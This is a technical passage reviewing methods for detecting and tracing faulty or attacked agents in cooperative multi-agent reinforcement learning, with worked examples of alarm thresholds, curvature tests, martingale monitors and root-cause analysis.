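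For example, suppose an action has four dimensions, so that $m=-2$ and $\sigma\approx1.41$, and that the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 10. If a fault lowers the score to −6 and holds it there, each step adds $(-2+6)/1.41-0.5\approx2.33$ to $c_t^-$. Starting from zero, the sum reaches 9.31 after four steps and 11.64 after five, so the alarm sounds at the fifth step. A milder fault that holds the score at −3 adds only 0.21 per step and takes 49 steps to detect. At −2.7 the sum never builds up, because the shift divided by $\sigma$ is smaller than the slack. The time of an alarm depends on the size of a fault as well as on when it began.

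Kazari and colleagues tested this version in four environments. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Tag, three predators hunt a prey, and in World Comm, a team of four chases an opponent. In Pistonball, ten pistons roll a ball across the screen. They attacked one agent at a time and ran 500 episodes for each attack. The most damaging attacker was a policy trained to minimize the team's reward. Another chose actions at random, and a third shifted each action slightly in the direction the agent's own critic rated lower.

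| Attack | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: reward | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Trained attacker: AUC (reward) | 0.996 (−107.6) | 0.993 (64.9) | 0.995 (26.7) | 0.999 (83.1) |
| Random actions: AUC (reward) | 0.995 (−75.6) | 0.843 (68.1) | 0.677 (30.4) | 0.997 (202.1) |
| Small shifts: AUC (reward) | 0.674 (−42.7) | 0.653 (90.4) | 0.884 (34.7) | 0.581 (215.1) |

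The detector almost always caught the trained attacker. At a very low false alarm rate, it took fewer than five steps on average, excluding episodes in which it never raised an alarm.

A fault can hurt the team a good deal and still look nearly normal to this detector. In Multiwalker, small shifts did about a third as much damage as the trained attacker, and the AUC was 0.674. In World Comm, random actions did about two-thirds as much damage as the trained attacker, and the AUC was 0.677. These two results don't fit Kazari and colleagues' conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. The small shifts in Pistonball do fit it, since they reduced the team's reward by only about 6%.

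An adapted version of the 2023 detector, which divides the actions into intervals, worked better for some of these weak cases. Its AUC for small shifts in Tag was 0.858, compared with 0.653 for the Gaussian version. A slight change can push an action into another interval, so it counts as a different action.

The results also depend on the slack setting. For random actions in Multiwalker, the AUC was 0.85 with no slack, 0.99 with a slack of 0.5 and 0.55 with a slack of 1. The main experiments used values from 0.05 in Pistonball to 0.75 in Tag. An engineer who doesn't know which fault to expect cannot choose the slack by comparing results like these. The cumulative sum did improve detection, though. Replacing it with a window average lowered the AUC for random actions from 0.995 to 0.68 in Multiwalker and from 0.997 to 0.83 in Pistonball.

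Modeling how the parts of an action vary together also matters. In Tag, a simpler detector that treated the parts as independent scored 0.53 against random actions, barely above chance, compared with 0.84 for the full version. The parts of a healthy agent's action are strongly correlated in Tag, and random actions break that correlation even though each part may look plausible by itself.

The detector still performed well when two agents were attacked at once in Multiwalker and Pistonball. An episode counted as detected only if the detector flagged both agents, and the AUC was between 0.983 and 0.998 for the trained attacker and random actions. Kazari and colleagues didn't test the small shifts in this setting, so the result covers only faults that the detector already caught easily in those environments.

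The method doesn't need access to the monitored agent's policy, but it needs fault-free episodes (5,000 or 20,000 here) and an observer that can see or infer the agent's actions. A team of $K$ agents may need up to $K(K-1)$ networks. Observers with similar observations can share one network per monitored agent, which reduces the number to $K$. Sharing networks left the AUC roughly unchanged.

Each agent could instead look for anomalies in its own observations, which would take less computation. Kazari and colleagues tested a version of this, but its AUC against the trained attacker was only 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. This method also can't identify which teammate caused the anomalous observations.

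Because the prediction depends on the current situation, this detector comes fairly close to the stricter meaning of deviation from the previous section, in which an agent deviates only if its action is strange given what it observed. When agent 3 drifts towards landmark B and agent 2 makes way, a good predictor should predict agent 2's move. But the predictor was trained on healthy episodes, in which agent 3 rarely or never drifted like that, so its prediction for agent 2 may be poor just when the detector needs it. The predictor also uses the observer's view of the situation, not agent 2's.

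A single Gaussian is a poor model of a teammate that may do one of two quite different things. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the predicted mean is straight ahead, so driving into the obstacle gets the best possible score. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation would fail if the action distribution had several separate peaks, and suggest that a centralized detector might work better in such environments.

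### Measuring curvature with the Taylor remainder

Shefin and colleagues look inside the policy instead of predicting it from outside. Let $a^*$ be the action that agent $i$'s policy rates highest at its current observation $o_t$. Their cost is

$$J_i(o) = -\log \pi_i(a^* \mid o),$$

with $a^*$ held fixed while the observation $o$ varies. The cost is close to zero when the policy is confident in $a^*$. The test nudges the observation by a small amount $\eta$ and compares the new cost with a straight-line extrapolation from the old one:

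$$\mathcal{L}_i = J_i(o_t+\eta) - J_i(o_t) - \nabla J_i(o_t)^\top \eta \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top \nabla^2 J_i(o_t)\,\eta.$$

This difference is the Taylor remainder. It measures how sharply the cost curves near the current observation. The procedure forms the first stage of their method and has three steps:

1. Run the healthy team and record the remainders to establish a normal range for each agent.
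2. In the failed episode, compute every agent's remainder at every step.
3. Flag an agent when its remainder goes well beyond its normal range. The first agent flagged becomes the initial candidate for the source.

Shefin and colleagues don't specify a number for how far beyond the range counts as "significantly" in step 3.

A policy with two actions and a single number $o$ as its observation shows what the remainder responds to. Let the probability of the preferred action be $1/(1+e^{-4o})$ for positive $o$, which makes the cost $\log(1+e^{-4o})$. At $o=0.1$ the policy gives its preferred action a probability of 60%, and at $o=1$ about 98%. With $\eta=0.1$:

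| Observation | Cost before nudge | Cost after nudge | Straight-line estimate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $o=0.1$ | 0.5130 | 0.3711 | 0.3525 | 0.0186 |
| $o=1$ | 0.0181 | 0.0122 | 0.0110 | 0.0012 |

The remainder is about 15 times as large where the policy is undecided. (The half-curvature approximation gives 0.0014 instead of 0.0012 at $o=1$ because the nudge is not infinitely small.) In this example, the test detects indecision, but a healthy agent can be undecided too. For instance, an agent in Simple Spread that is equally far from two free landmarks has good reason to be almost evenly split between them.

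The opposite error, missing a forced action, is also possible because the remainder never uses the action the agent actually took. This probably happened in the five-agent episode described earlier.

Even so, the first agent flagged was the attacked one in 84.0% to 99.1% of episodes, depending on the environment and training algorithm. The test probably works indirectly, because the forced action takes the agent into situations it rarely met in training, where its policy is less settled. Shefin and colleagues attribute HATRPO's better results to a smoother policy, which gives a cleaner signal than MADDPG's.

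The test comes from work on single agents. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, wanted to find out whether someone had tampered with the image an Atari-playing agent sees. They chose the nudge by taking the sign of each component of the cost's gradient and scaling the result:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J)}{\lVert\nabla J\rVert_2}.$$

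They then recorded the mean $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma(\mathcal{L})$ of the remainder in a normal run, and flagged an observation when

$$|\mathcal{L} - \bar{\mathcal{L}}| > t\,\sigma(\mathcal{L}),$$

where the user chooses $t$. Each check takes one gradient computation and two evaluations of the policy. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of normal observations, the test caught between 68.7% and 100% of the tampered ones, across six attacks and seven games. A cruder version, which simply measured how much the cost changed under random noise, did worse in nearly every case.

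Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen give a theoretical reason to expect this. An attacker who tampers with an image searches for a similar image that makes the agent favour a wrong action. If the search ends at a local minimum, the cost there cannot curve steeply downwards in any direction, because a slightly different image would then have a lower cost. Normal images do not come from such a search, so the cost around them can curve steeply downwards. In the experiments, the remainders were mostly negative for normal images and clearly higher for tampered ones.

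That argument does not apply to the experiments by Shefin and colleagues, who replaced actions and left observations alone, so nobody searched for the observations their agents received after the attack. Their experiments need a different justification, which is that high curvature marks a state where small changes in the observation can cause large changes in behaviour. The two-action example supports this, but it also shows why such a state can occur when nothing has gone wrong. The test should be better justified when sensors are deliberately corrupted, because the original theory applies directly there.

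### Comparing agents with each other

Both methods so far need recordings of the team operating normally. Murimi's BARD-MARL, published in June 2026, mostly avoids this need by looking for agents in a large team that differ from the rest. This approach suits its traffic grids, where dozens of agents do much the same job.

The first kind of evidence is a policy graph, which summarises how an agent behaved over a whole recording. BARD-MARL sorts all the agents' observations into eight clusters of similar traffic conditions. Each node of the graph combines a cluster with an action, and each arrow shows how often the agent went from one node to another. A healthy junction with four phases could visit up to 32 nodes, but a junction stuck on one phase can visit at most eight. BARD-MARL computes features of the graph, such as its size, density and how predictable the transitions are. It also computes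 simpler statistics, including the average reward and how often the agent repeated its most common action.

The second kind of evidence comes from the communication system. The underlying policy, called BayesG, assigns a probability $q_{ij}^t$ to agent $i$ using information from its neighbour $j$ at step $t$. Murimi calls these probabilities masks, and training nudges them towards 0.2 so that agents communicate sparingly. BARD-MARL measures how far they have moved from that value:

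$$k_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_j \left[ q_{ij}^t \log\frac{q_{ij}^t}{0.2} + (1-q_{ij}^t)\log\frac{1-q_{ij}^t}{0.8}\right].$$

A link with probability 0.2 adds nothing to the sum, and a link with probability 0.9 adds about 1.15. The measure reflects how much agent $i$ listens to its neighbours, not how much they listen to it.

An algorithm called Isolation Forest uses the features to rank the agents. It repeatedly splits the agents into groups at random, and ranks agents as more suspicious if fewer splits separate them from the rest. One version of BARD-MARL averages the mask measure with the forest's score for the graph features, and another gives all the features to a single forest.

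Murimi made 10%, 20% or 30% of the junctions faulty. Besides the sensor noise and inverted queues described earlier, the faults included junctions that stayed on one phase and groups of junctions that all aimed for the same phase. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing faulty agents from healthy ones, averaged over the three percentages, first for 25 junctions and then for 100.

| Evidence | Inverted queues | Sensor noise | Fixed phase | Coordinated phase |
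|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy graph | 0.589 / 0.503 | 0.541 / 0.524 | 0.584 / 0.895 | 0.602 / 0.880 |
| Masks | 0.719 / 0.331 | 0.538 / 0.348 | 0.289 / 0.340 | 0.324 / 0.341 |
| Both, scores averaged | 0.752 / 0.388 | 0.530 / 0.411 | 0.364 / 0.742 | 0.392 / 0.721 |
| Both, in a single forest | 0.636 / 0.571 | 0.488 / 0.541 | 0.592 / 0.905 | 0.607 / 0.889 |
| Unusual observations (baseline) | 0.620 / 0.628 | 0.511 / 0.607 | 0.337 / 0.705 | 0.380 / 0.713 |

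The best results came from the large grid with 10% of junctions faulty, where the single forest reached 0.982 for both fixed and coordinated phases. Roughly eight of the ten junctions the detector flagged for these faults were faulty. The detector received the true share of faulty junctions and flagged that many, but in a real city nobody would know that share.

Sensor faults were much harder to find. On the large grid, a simple baseline that checked for unusual observations worked better than any version of BARD-MARL, though not well. On the small grid, another baseline, which checked the consistency of messages, averaged 0.632 over the three faults it could handle, compared with 0.612 for the single forest on the same three.

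Several figures for the masks are well below 0.5, so the masks made healthy junctions look more suspicious than faulty ones. This makes some sense for a fixed phase, because the faulty junction still receives correct observations and its use of them may look normal, while its neighbours adapt to the traffic it causes. That would not explain why the masks were useful for inverted queues on the small grid but worse than chance on the large one. An engineer could not safely rely on the masks without first testing them on the grid in question.

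BARD-MARL's main drawback for finding a source agent is that it gives each agent one score for a whole recording. The score does not show when an agent became abnormal, so it cannot show whether one junction went wrong before another. The method also needs enough similar agents to establish what is normal, and in Simple Spread, which has three agents, a single agent is a third of the team.

Murimi also tried cutting the communication links to flagged junctions, without retraining the policy. The results missed the preset success criteria, and one test under sensor noise showed a statistically significant deterioration. Cutting a link stops bad messages, but a faulty traffic light still controls the cars at its junction. If the flag is wrong, the neighbours lose useful information.

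### Choosing a threshold

AUC summarizes how a detector performs over all possible thresholds, but someone monitoring a team has to choose one. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the score is more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean in healthy episodes. The rule is easy to apply, but its false alarm rate depends on the shape of the score's distribution.

In Pistonball, an action has one dimension, so the Gaussian score $z_t$ from Kazari and colleagues is minus half of a squared variable and has a long lower tail. A healthy agent's score has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. If the prediction is exactly right, that score falls more than three standard deviations below the mean 2.2% of the time, about 16 times as often as the 0.13% expected from a bell curve.

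Setting the threshold at a quantile avoids the problem. For example, the threshold can be the value that only 1% of scores from healthy episodes exceed. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) compares the two rules for deciding when a team's reward is low enough to count as a failure. It uses quantiles to compare methods across environments because a quantile fixes the baseline failure rate without assuming a particular distribution. The same reasoning applies to a single agent's deviation score.

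A detector that checks every agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. An episode of Simple Spread with three agents and 25 steps involves 75 checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 53% of healthy episodes will contain at least one. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the true figure is probably lower, but it will still be far above 1%. One simple remedy is to record the most extreme score in each healthy episode and set the threshold at a quantile of those scores. This controls the rate of false alarms per episode, which is usually what an engineer cares about.

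This works for episodes of a fixed length. A traffic system runs indefinitely, and any fixed per-step error rate will produce a false alarm sooner or later. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper from January 2026, offer a test whose guarantee holds however long the monitoring lasts and whenever one decides to stop. For each agent it compares the intended policy $\pi_i$ with a suspected faulty policy $\pi_i^{(1)}$ and multiplies the likelihood ratios over time:

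$$M_{i,t} = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{\pi_i^{(1)}(a_{i,s}\mid s_s)}{\pi_i(a_{i,s}\mid s_s)},$$

where $s_s$ is the state at step $s$. One can think of $M_{i,t}$ as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the agent is faulty. If the agent follows its intended policy, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches $b$ is then at most $1/b$. With $n$ agents, a threshold of $n/\alpha$ keeps the chance of any false alarm, at any time, at or below $\alpha$.

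Suppose a healthy agent brakes 20% of the time in some situation, and a suspected fault would make it brake 60% of the time. Each time the agent brakes, its wealth is multiplied by 0.6/0.2 = 3. Each time it doesn't, its wealth is multiplied by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. These factors average to 1 for a healthy agent. For a team of five with $\alpha=0.01$, the threshold is 500, which an agent passes if it brakes six times in a row, since $3^6=729$. A faulty agent will not brake every time, but Gauthier and colleagues prove a bound that gives an expected detection time of at most about 19 steps in this example.

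Smaller deviations take much longer to detect. In a simulated game of soccer on a grid, detection time grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the deviation, so halving the deviation made detection take about four times as long. The monitor also works when the exact fault is unknown, because it can average the wealth over many possible faults and keep the guarantee. With this averaging, detection time in a predator–prey simulation followed the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ pattern.

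What the monitor does need is the intended policy, with its exact probabilities. For a jointly trained team this is a lighter requirement than it sounds, because the developer has the trained networks. The difficulties lie elsewhere:

- A policy that always picks the same action in the same situation gives every other action a probability of zero. The ratio is then undefined, but no statistics are needed either, since a single departure proves a fault.
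- The monitor needs the observations that a working sensor would have given, or it will miss sensor faults.
- If the monitor estimates the policy from outside, as the action-prediction detectors do, errors in the estimate can make the bets unfair. The guarantee no longer holds.

When these conditions are met, the test is very useful for finding a source because the fairness of the bets depends only on how agent $i$ chooses its action in the situation it faces, not on how that situation arose. A healthy teammate that reacts to a faulty one is still following its own policy, so its wealth has no tendency to grow. Of the detectors described here, this one comes closest to the stricter meaning of deviation.

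Gauthier and colleagues also describe a test for simple repeated games that doesn't require knowing the policy. It does require knowing the reward each agent would have received for every alternative action, which would take a simulator in most MARL environments. They leave open how to test agents without knowing either the policy or these rewards.

A late fault is harder to catch with a product that starts at the first step. In the braking example, a healthy agent's wealth typically shrinks by more than a quarter at each step, because the frequent losses outweigh the occasional gains. After 15 healthy steps it is usually below 0.01, and the gains from a fault that begins then must first offset that decline. The cumulative sum avoids this problem by never falling below zero. E-detectors adapt the betting approach to changes that may begin at any time, but they control the average time before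 a false alarm, not the chance of ever having one.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) discusses related tests that don't need a model of normal behaviour. They assume only that healthy data would look the same in any order, but most episodes fit this assumption poorly. For example, agents in Simple Spread travel first and then hold their positions, so even a healthy agent's scores may change halfway through.

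A theoretical guarantee can be worthless in practice if its assumptions are violated. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied e-detectors to real streams of forecasts, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor raises an alarm on clean data alongside any theoretical guarantee. This is easy for a MARL team to do, since a simulator can produce as many healthy episodes as needed.

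Lowering the threshold won't help when every agent is behaving normally and the team still fails. Gross and colleagues study such failures, where each agent takes the action it rates highest but the actions don't work well together. They look for situations where the agents disagree about how much reward to expect. If one agent expects a total reward of 100 from the current situation and its teammate expects 20, at least one of them is wrong, since they share a reward. In most of their tests across four environments, starting episodes from situations with a large gap exposed more failures than random or search-based testing did. The comparison requires each agent to have its own estimate of the value of its actions. It would not suit teams trained with MADDPG or HATRPO, because Gross and colleagues consider disagreement meaningless when the critics are shared or take every agent's actions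 as input.

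## Why the first alarm can name the wrong agent

In a downstream-first case, the detector flags an affected agent before the source agent. Most of the wrong first alarms in the experiments by Shefin and colleagues were probably downstream-first cases, although a chance false alarm on an unaffected teammate would also be counted as wrong. In Simple Spread, increasing the team from three agents to five raised the share of wrong first alarms from 4.3% to 11.9% for agents trained with MADDPG, but only from 0.9% to 1.1% for agents trained with HATRPO.

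In the five-agent MADDPG episode mentioned earlier, agent 3 was attacked from step 5 to step 8, but the first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7. The scores of agents 0 and 2 had also risen, though not enough to trigger an alarm. Agent 1's score stayed high the longest, so choosing the agent with either the earliest or the longest alarm would pick agent 1, which was not attacked.

Shefin and colleagues suggest three reasons why the first agent flagged may not be the one that started the failure. A sensitive teammate may amplify a small deviation. Agents observe each other through the environment, so one agent's deviation changes what the others see. The team may also be in a state where coordination is fragile and small disturbances grow. In this episode, they found that agents 0, 2 and 3 all strongly influenced agent 1 just before step 7.

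A simpler explanation is that the Taylor remainder doesn't detect forced actions. If agent 3's score never responded to the attack, any teammate that crossed its own threshold would have been flagged before agent 3, even if it reacted only weakly. A single episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### When the affected agent crosses its threshold first

A simple model shows how the causes combine. Suppose the source agent's deviation score starts at zero and rises by $s$ per step from step $t_0$. The affected agent's score shows the same drift multiplied by $g$, after a delay of $d$ steps:

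$$D_{\text{src}}(t) = s\,(t - t_0), \qquad D_{\text{aff}}(t) = g s\,(t - t_0 - d),$$

with each score at zero until its drift begins. If the thresholds are $\theta_{\text{src}}$ and $\theta_{\text{aff}}$, the scores reach them at

$$T_{\text{src}} = t_0 + \frac{\theta_{\text{src}}}{s}, \qquad T_{\text{aff}} = t_0 + d + \frac{\theta_{\text{aff}}}{g s}.$$

The affected agent alarms first when $T_{\text{aff}} < T_{\text{src}}$, which gives

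$$d < \frac{\theta_{\text{src}}}{s} - \frac{\theta_{\text{aff}}}{g s}.$$

The right-hand side is the time the source's score takes to reach its threshold, minus the time the affected agent's score takes to reach its own threshold once it starts to rise. If the fault takes longer than this difference to reach the affected agent, the source alarms first.

With $s = 0.5$, $g = 4$, $d = 1$, $t_0 = 5$ and both thresholds at 3, the right-hand side is $6 - 1.5 = 4.5$, which is above the delay of 1.

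| Step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source agent's score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | **3** |
| Affected agent's score | 0 | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The affected agent reaches its threshold at time 7.5, so its alarm comes at step 8. The source agent's alarm comes at step 11.

The first alarm is most likely to name the wrong agent when the fault grows slowly. If the same fault grew six times as fast, at 3 per step, the source would raise an alarm at step 6 and the affected agent at step 7. A source whose score levels off below its threshold never raises an alarm, so even a long delay doesn't help. Agent 3 may be an example. Coordinated faults may be another, because attackers that act together can look less uncertain than isolated faulty agents, as Murimi points out.

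Random noise would rarely correct the order of the alarms in the worked example. If both scores also fluctuate independently at each step, with a standard deviation of 1, the source alarms first in only about 3.5% of episodes.

A detector that accumulates evidence can add a further delay. In the cumulative-sum example from the previous section, a score that drops to −3 takes 49 steps to trigger an alarm, while one that drops to −6 takes five. If the source's score drops to −3 and a teammate's drops to −6, the detector will flag the teammate first even if the teammate's score drops 43 steps later.

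### Changing the thresholds

In the timing condition, $g$ appears only in the ratio $\theta_{\text{aff}}/g$. An agent that amplifies the drift fourfold therefore alarms at the same time as one that doesn't amplify it but has a threshold a quarter as high. Thresholds can easily differ this much under the standard-deviation rule, which gives an agent that usually sits still on its landmark a much lower threshold than one whose scores vary widely in healthy operation. Alarm times alone can't show whether an agent amplified the fault or had a stricter threshold.

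Changing the thresholds can make the source agent's alarm go off first, but this has a drawback. The table is based on healthy scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Source threshold | Affected agent's threshold | Source alarm | Affected agent's alarm | False alarms per healthy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Step 11 | Step 8 | 0.13% for each |
| 1 | 3 | Step 7 | Step 8 | 15.9% for the source, 0.13% for the other |
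| 3 | 10.5 | Step 11 | Step 12 | 0.13% for the source, almost none for the other |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | 30.9% for each |

Lowering only the source's threshold to 1 makes its false alarms more than 100 times as frequent. In a healthy episode of 25 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from about 3% to about 99%. Raising only the affected agent's threshold doesn't increase false alarms, but it makes that agent's own faults hard to detect. If the same slow fault started in that agent at step 5, its score would not reach 10.5 until step 26, after the episode had ended.

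Both changes also require knowing in advance which agent is the source. Otherwise, an engineer can only lower every threshold. In this example, the common threshold has to fall to 0.5 before the source's alarm clearly comes first, and at that level almost a third of all healthy checks trigger an alarm.

Setting alarm thresholds by quantile instead of by standard deviations removes part of the problem. The 2019 preprint of *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* gives an example in which the effect is the cube of the cause. Suppose the cause follows a bell curve and takes a value three standard deviations from its mean. The effect is then about seven standard deviations from its own mean, although the two events are equally rare. A threshold of five standard deviations would flag only the effect. A threshold set at the same quantile of each variable's healthy behaviour would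 flag both together.

### Choosing the strongest alarm instead

If the earliest alarm is unreliable, one alternative is to choose the agent with the most extreme score. There is some theory behind this. Let $p$ be the probability that a healthy agent would produce a score at least as extreme as the one observed, and define the calibrated score as $S = -\log p$. As Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, prove under certain assumptions, an anomaly with score $S(x)$ causes one with a higher score $S(y)$ with a probability of at most

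$$e^{-(S(y) - S(x))},$$

as long as the affected part of the system works normally. An anomaly with a score of 3, which is about a one-in-20 event, would lead to one with a score of 8 less than 1% of the time. On this scale, large amplification should be rare.

This reassurance may not hold for an attacked team. The 2022 conference version of *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* states the causal form of the result for anomalies that occur in their natural proportions, but an attacker who forces the worst available action deliberately picks the rare cases in which a small deviation has a large effect. In simulations by Okati and colleagues, choosing the highest score also worked less well than the better of the methods that used a map of which variables influence which, although it improved as the injected fault grew stronger.

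The first alarm can also name the wrong agent when there is no attacker. The preprint's example has an input $X$ and an output $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and the noise $N$ both normally vary with a standard deviation of 1. Someone sets $X$ to 2, and $N$ happens to be 1, so $Y$ is 3. Since $Y$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, it is about 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, slightly further out than $X$. But most of that deviation came from $X$, and noise of 1 or more occurs about 16% of the time, so nothing unusual happened at $Y$.

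### Unusual overall and unusual given the inputs

The output in that example is unusual overall, but it isn't very unusual given its input. The stricter meaning of deviation introduced earlier rests on this distinction. In the Simple Spread example where agent 2 gives way to agent 3 at landmark B, suppose the two moves have the following frequencies in healthy episodes:

| Move | Share of all steps | Share of steps with similar observations |
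|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 moves towards B | 20% | 0.5% |
| Agent 2 leaves B | 1% | 80% |

Agent 3 often moves in that direction, but almost never when B is occupied and C is free. Agent 2 rarely leaves B, but usually does when a teammate approaches. A detector that uses overall frequencies therefore flags agent 2 and misses agent 3. Taking the agents' observations into account corrects both errors, because only behaviour that is unusual given an agent's observations indicates a source.

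For a measured quantity, the preprint uses a conditional score:

$$S(x_j \mid pa_j) = \frac{\lvert x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid pa_j]\rvert}{\sigma_{X_j \mid pa_j}},$$

where $pa_j$ are the values of the variables that directly influence $X_j$, and $\sigma_{X_j \mid pa_j}$ is the usual spread around the prediction. The overall score is the same except that it uses the plain mean and standard deviation.

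The preprint applies both scores to a gauge at New Jumbles Rock in England, just below the point where three rivers meet. On 16 March 2019, the flow there was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean. The conditional score, which accounts for the flow at gauges upstream on the three rivers, was only 2.39. The flow was so high because so much water was coming down the rivers. In simulations with 190 random networks containing deliberately disturbed variables, the conditional score was better than the overall score at finding those variables, whatever the strength of the disturbance.

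The 2022 version also calculates how much each variable contributed to a given anomaly, which requires knowing which variables influence which. When Budhathoki and his co-authors hid 10%, 20% and 40% of these links, their ranking of the injected faults became less accurate, but it was never worse than a ranking by overall scores. They warn against generalising from this result, because a badly wrong model of how the variables interact could do more harm than a few missing links.

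Research on planned teams had already separated the place where a failure appears from its cause. *Models and Methods for Plan Diagnosis* (Roos and Witteveen) compares the observed state of a plan with the state expected from normal execution, and explains the difference by marking some of the plan's steps as abnormal. *Primary and secondary diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution* (de Jonge, Roos and Witteveen, 2008) calls this primary diagnosis. Secondary diagnosis then looks for why a step failed, and the cause may lie in an agent, its equipment or the environment.

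One example is a suitcase that doesn't arrive in Amsterdam. Eight steps could have failed, from labelling the suitcase to bringing it to the arrivals belt. If other luggage from the same flight has arrived, the only possible causes left are labelling, transport to sorting, and sorting. If the suitcase turns up in Amman, sorting becomes the likely failure, because the airport codes AMS and AMM differ by only one letter. Secondary diagnosis might then show that the sorting machine's sensor reads S as M, which would also make it possible to predict which other suitcases will go astray. The passenger notices the problem at the arrivals belt, even though the belt is working and the likely fault is in sorting.

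Micalizio and Torasso (2014), in *Cooperative Monitoring to Diagnose Multiagent Plans*, come closer to the problem of source and affected agents. They call a failure primary if it is a root cause and secondary if it is an indirect consequence of an earlier failure. De Jonge and colleagues use "secondary" differently. Micalizio and Torasso note that earlier work on plans had treated the failures of different actions as independent. In their view, repairing the primary failures should, in principle, also resolve the secondary ones.

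Their method relies on a plan that lists what each action supplies and which later actions use it. A jointly trained team has no such list. For example, agent 2 can hold landmark B only while agent 3 heads for C, but this dependence exists only in the trained policies.

### Where the conditional test breaks down

Faults often create unfamiliar states, in which a detector can flag a healthy agent. Suppose agent 2 backs away at speed $x^2$ when a teammate approaches at speed $x$, and that $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in healthy episodes. Within that range, the straight line $x - 0.25$ predicts agent 2's speed to within 0.01, so a detector might use it. If a fault then makes agent 3 approach at speed 2, the line predicts that agent 2 will back away at 1.75, but its actual speed is 4. With a standard deviation of 0.05 around the prediction, agent 2 is 45 standard deviations from its predicted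 speed, even though it is healthy.

Okati and colleagues call this kind of estimation ill-posed because analysing anomalies means using a model where it has little data. One of their methods avoids it by comparing overall scores along the known links and picking the variable whose score rises most above that of its most anomalous direct cause. This method needs no threshold, which removes one source of downstream-first errors. It was among the best methods in their simulations, which used networks of 50 variables.

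Looking for the largest rise in score relative to the influencing agents would probably not have helped in the five-agent episode. Agent 1's score was high and the scores of the agents that influenced it were lower, so the largest rise would have been at agent 1. A better way of comparing scores cannot solve this problem when the score of the agent where the fault started barely responds to the fault.

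Gauthier and colleagues check actions against the trained policy. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar states, because the policy gives a probability for each action even in situations that never occurred in training. The investigator still needs everything the policy used to choose the action.

When the log is missing information, the test can flag the wrong agent or miss the source. If agent 2 acts on a corrupted message that the log doesn't contain, its action looks strange given the recorded observations, and the test flags agent 2 instead of the sender. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* shows that this happens in general: when a root cause is unobserved, the first observed variables it affects look like root causes. The test can also miss a source agent with a faulty sensor if the log stores only the false reading.

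A hidden cause may also affect every agent at once. On 13 March 2019, three days before the peak at New Jumbles Rock, the conditional scores were very high at all four river gauges. The preprint suggests the cause was heavy rain that morning, which its model didn't include. Similarly, a sudden change in a team's environment could make several agents look like independent sources of a failure.

Feedback loops are harder to deal with when an investigator doesn't know how strongly the agents respond to each other. Imagine two agents that continually adjust their speeds to match, with $X_1$ and $X_2$ as their departures from normal speed:

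$$X_1 = 0.5\,X_2 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = 0.5\,X_1 + N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A fault adds 3 to agent 1's equation. With no other noise, the speeds settle at $X_1 = 4$ and $X_2 = 2$.

Suppose both coefficients are instead 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. In healthy operation, this version produces exactly the same variances and correlation as the first. It also produces $X_1 = 4$ and $X_2 = 2$ if a fault subtracts 6 from agent 2's equation. Each fault is three standard deviations of the noise in its own version, so its size doesn't identify which agent is at fault either. Rejecting the second version because its responses would grow with every round of adjustment requires an extra assumption that the team's responses settle down.

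*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* does not make this assumption. When relationships are linear and the fault is strong enough, its method produces a shortlist that contains the root cause and any variables that directly affect it and are on a loop with it. If there are no loops, the method can uniquely identify a single root cause. In Simple Spread, every agent observes every other agent, so the shortlist could include the whole team.

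A log of every step shows the order in which the agents in these loops could have influenced each other. Agent 2's action at step 6 can depend on what agent 3 did at step 5, but not on what agent 3 does at step 7. If the log contains each agent's full inputs, an investigator can check each action against the policy separately, even though the agents influence each other. This fails if the log stores only averages over many steps, because each average mixes an agent's own behaviour with its reactions to the others.

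## Tracing an alarm back through the critic's derivatives

Shefin and colleagues handle downstream-first cases with a second stage, which starts from the flagged agent and searches the preceding steps for a teammate that may have disturbed it. This stage draws its evidence from a critic that takes every agent's action as input, rather than from the policies, as the first stage does.

### Sensitivity and curvature

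Let $C_i$ be a cost based on agent $i$'s critic, such as the negative of the future reward it estimates. The second stage uses the first and second derivatives of this cost with respect to the action of a teammate $j$:

$$g_{ij} = \nabla_{a_j} C_i, \qquad H_{ij} = \nabla^2_{a_j} C_i.$$

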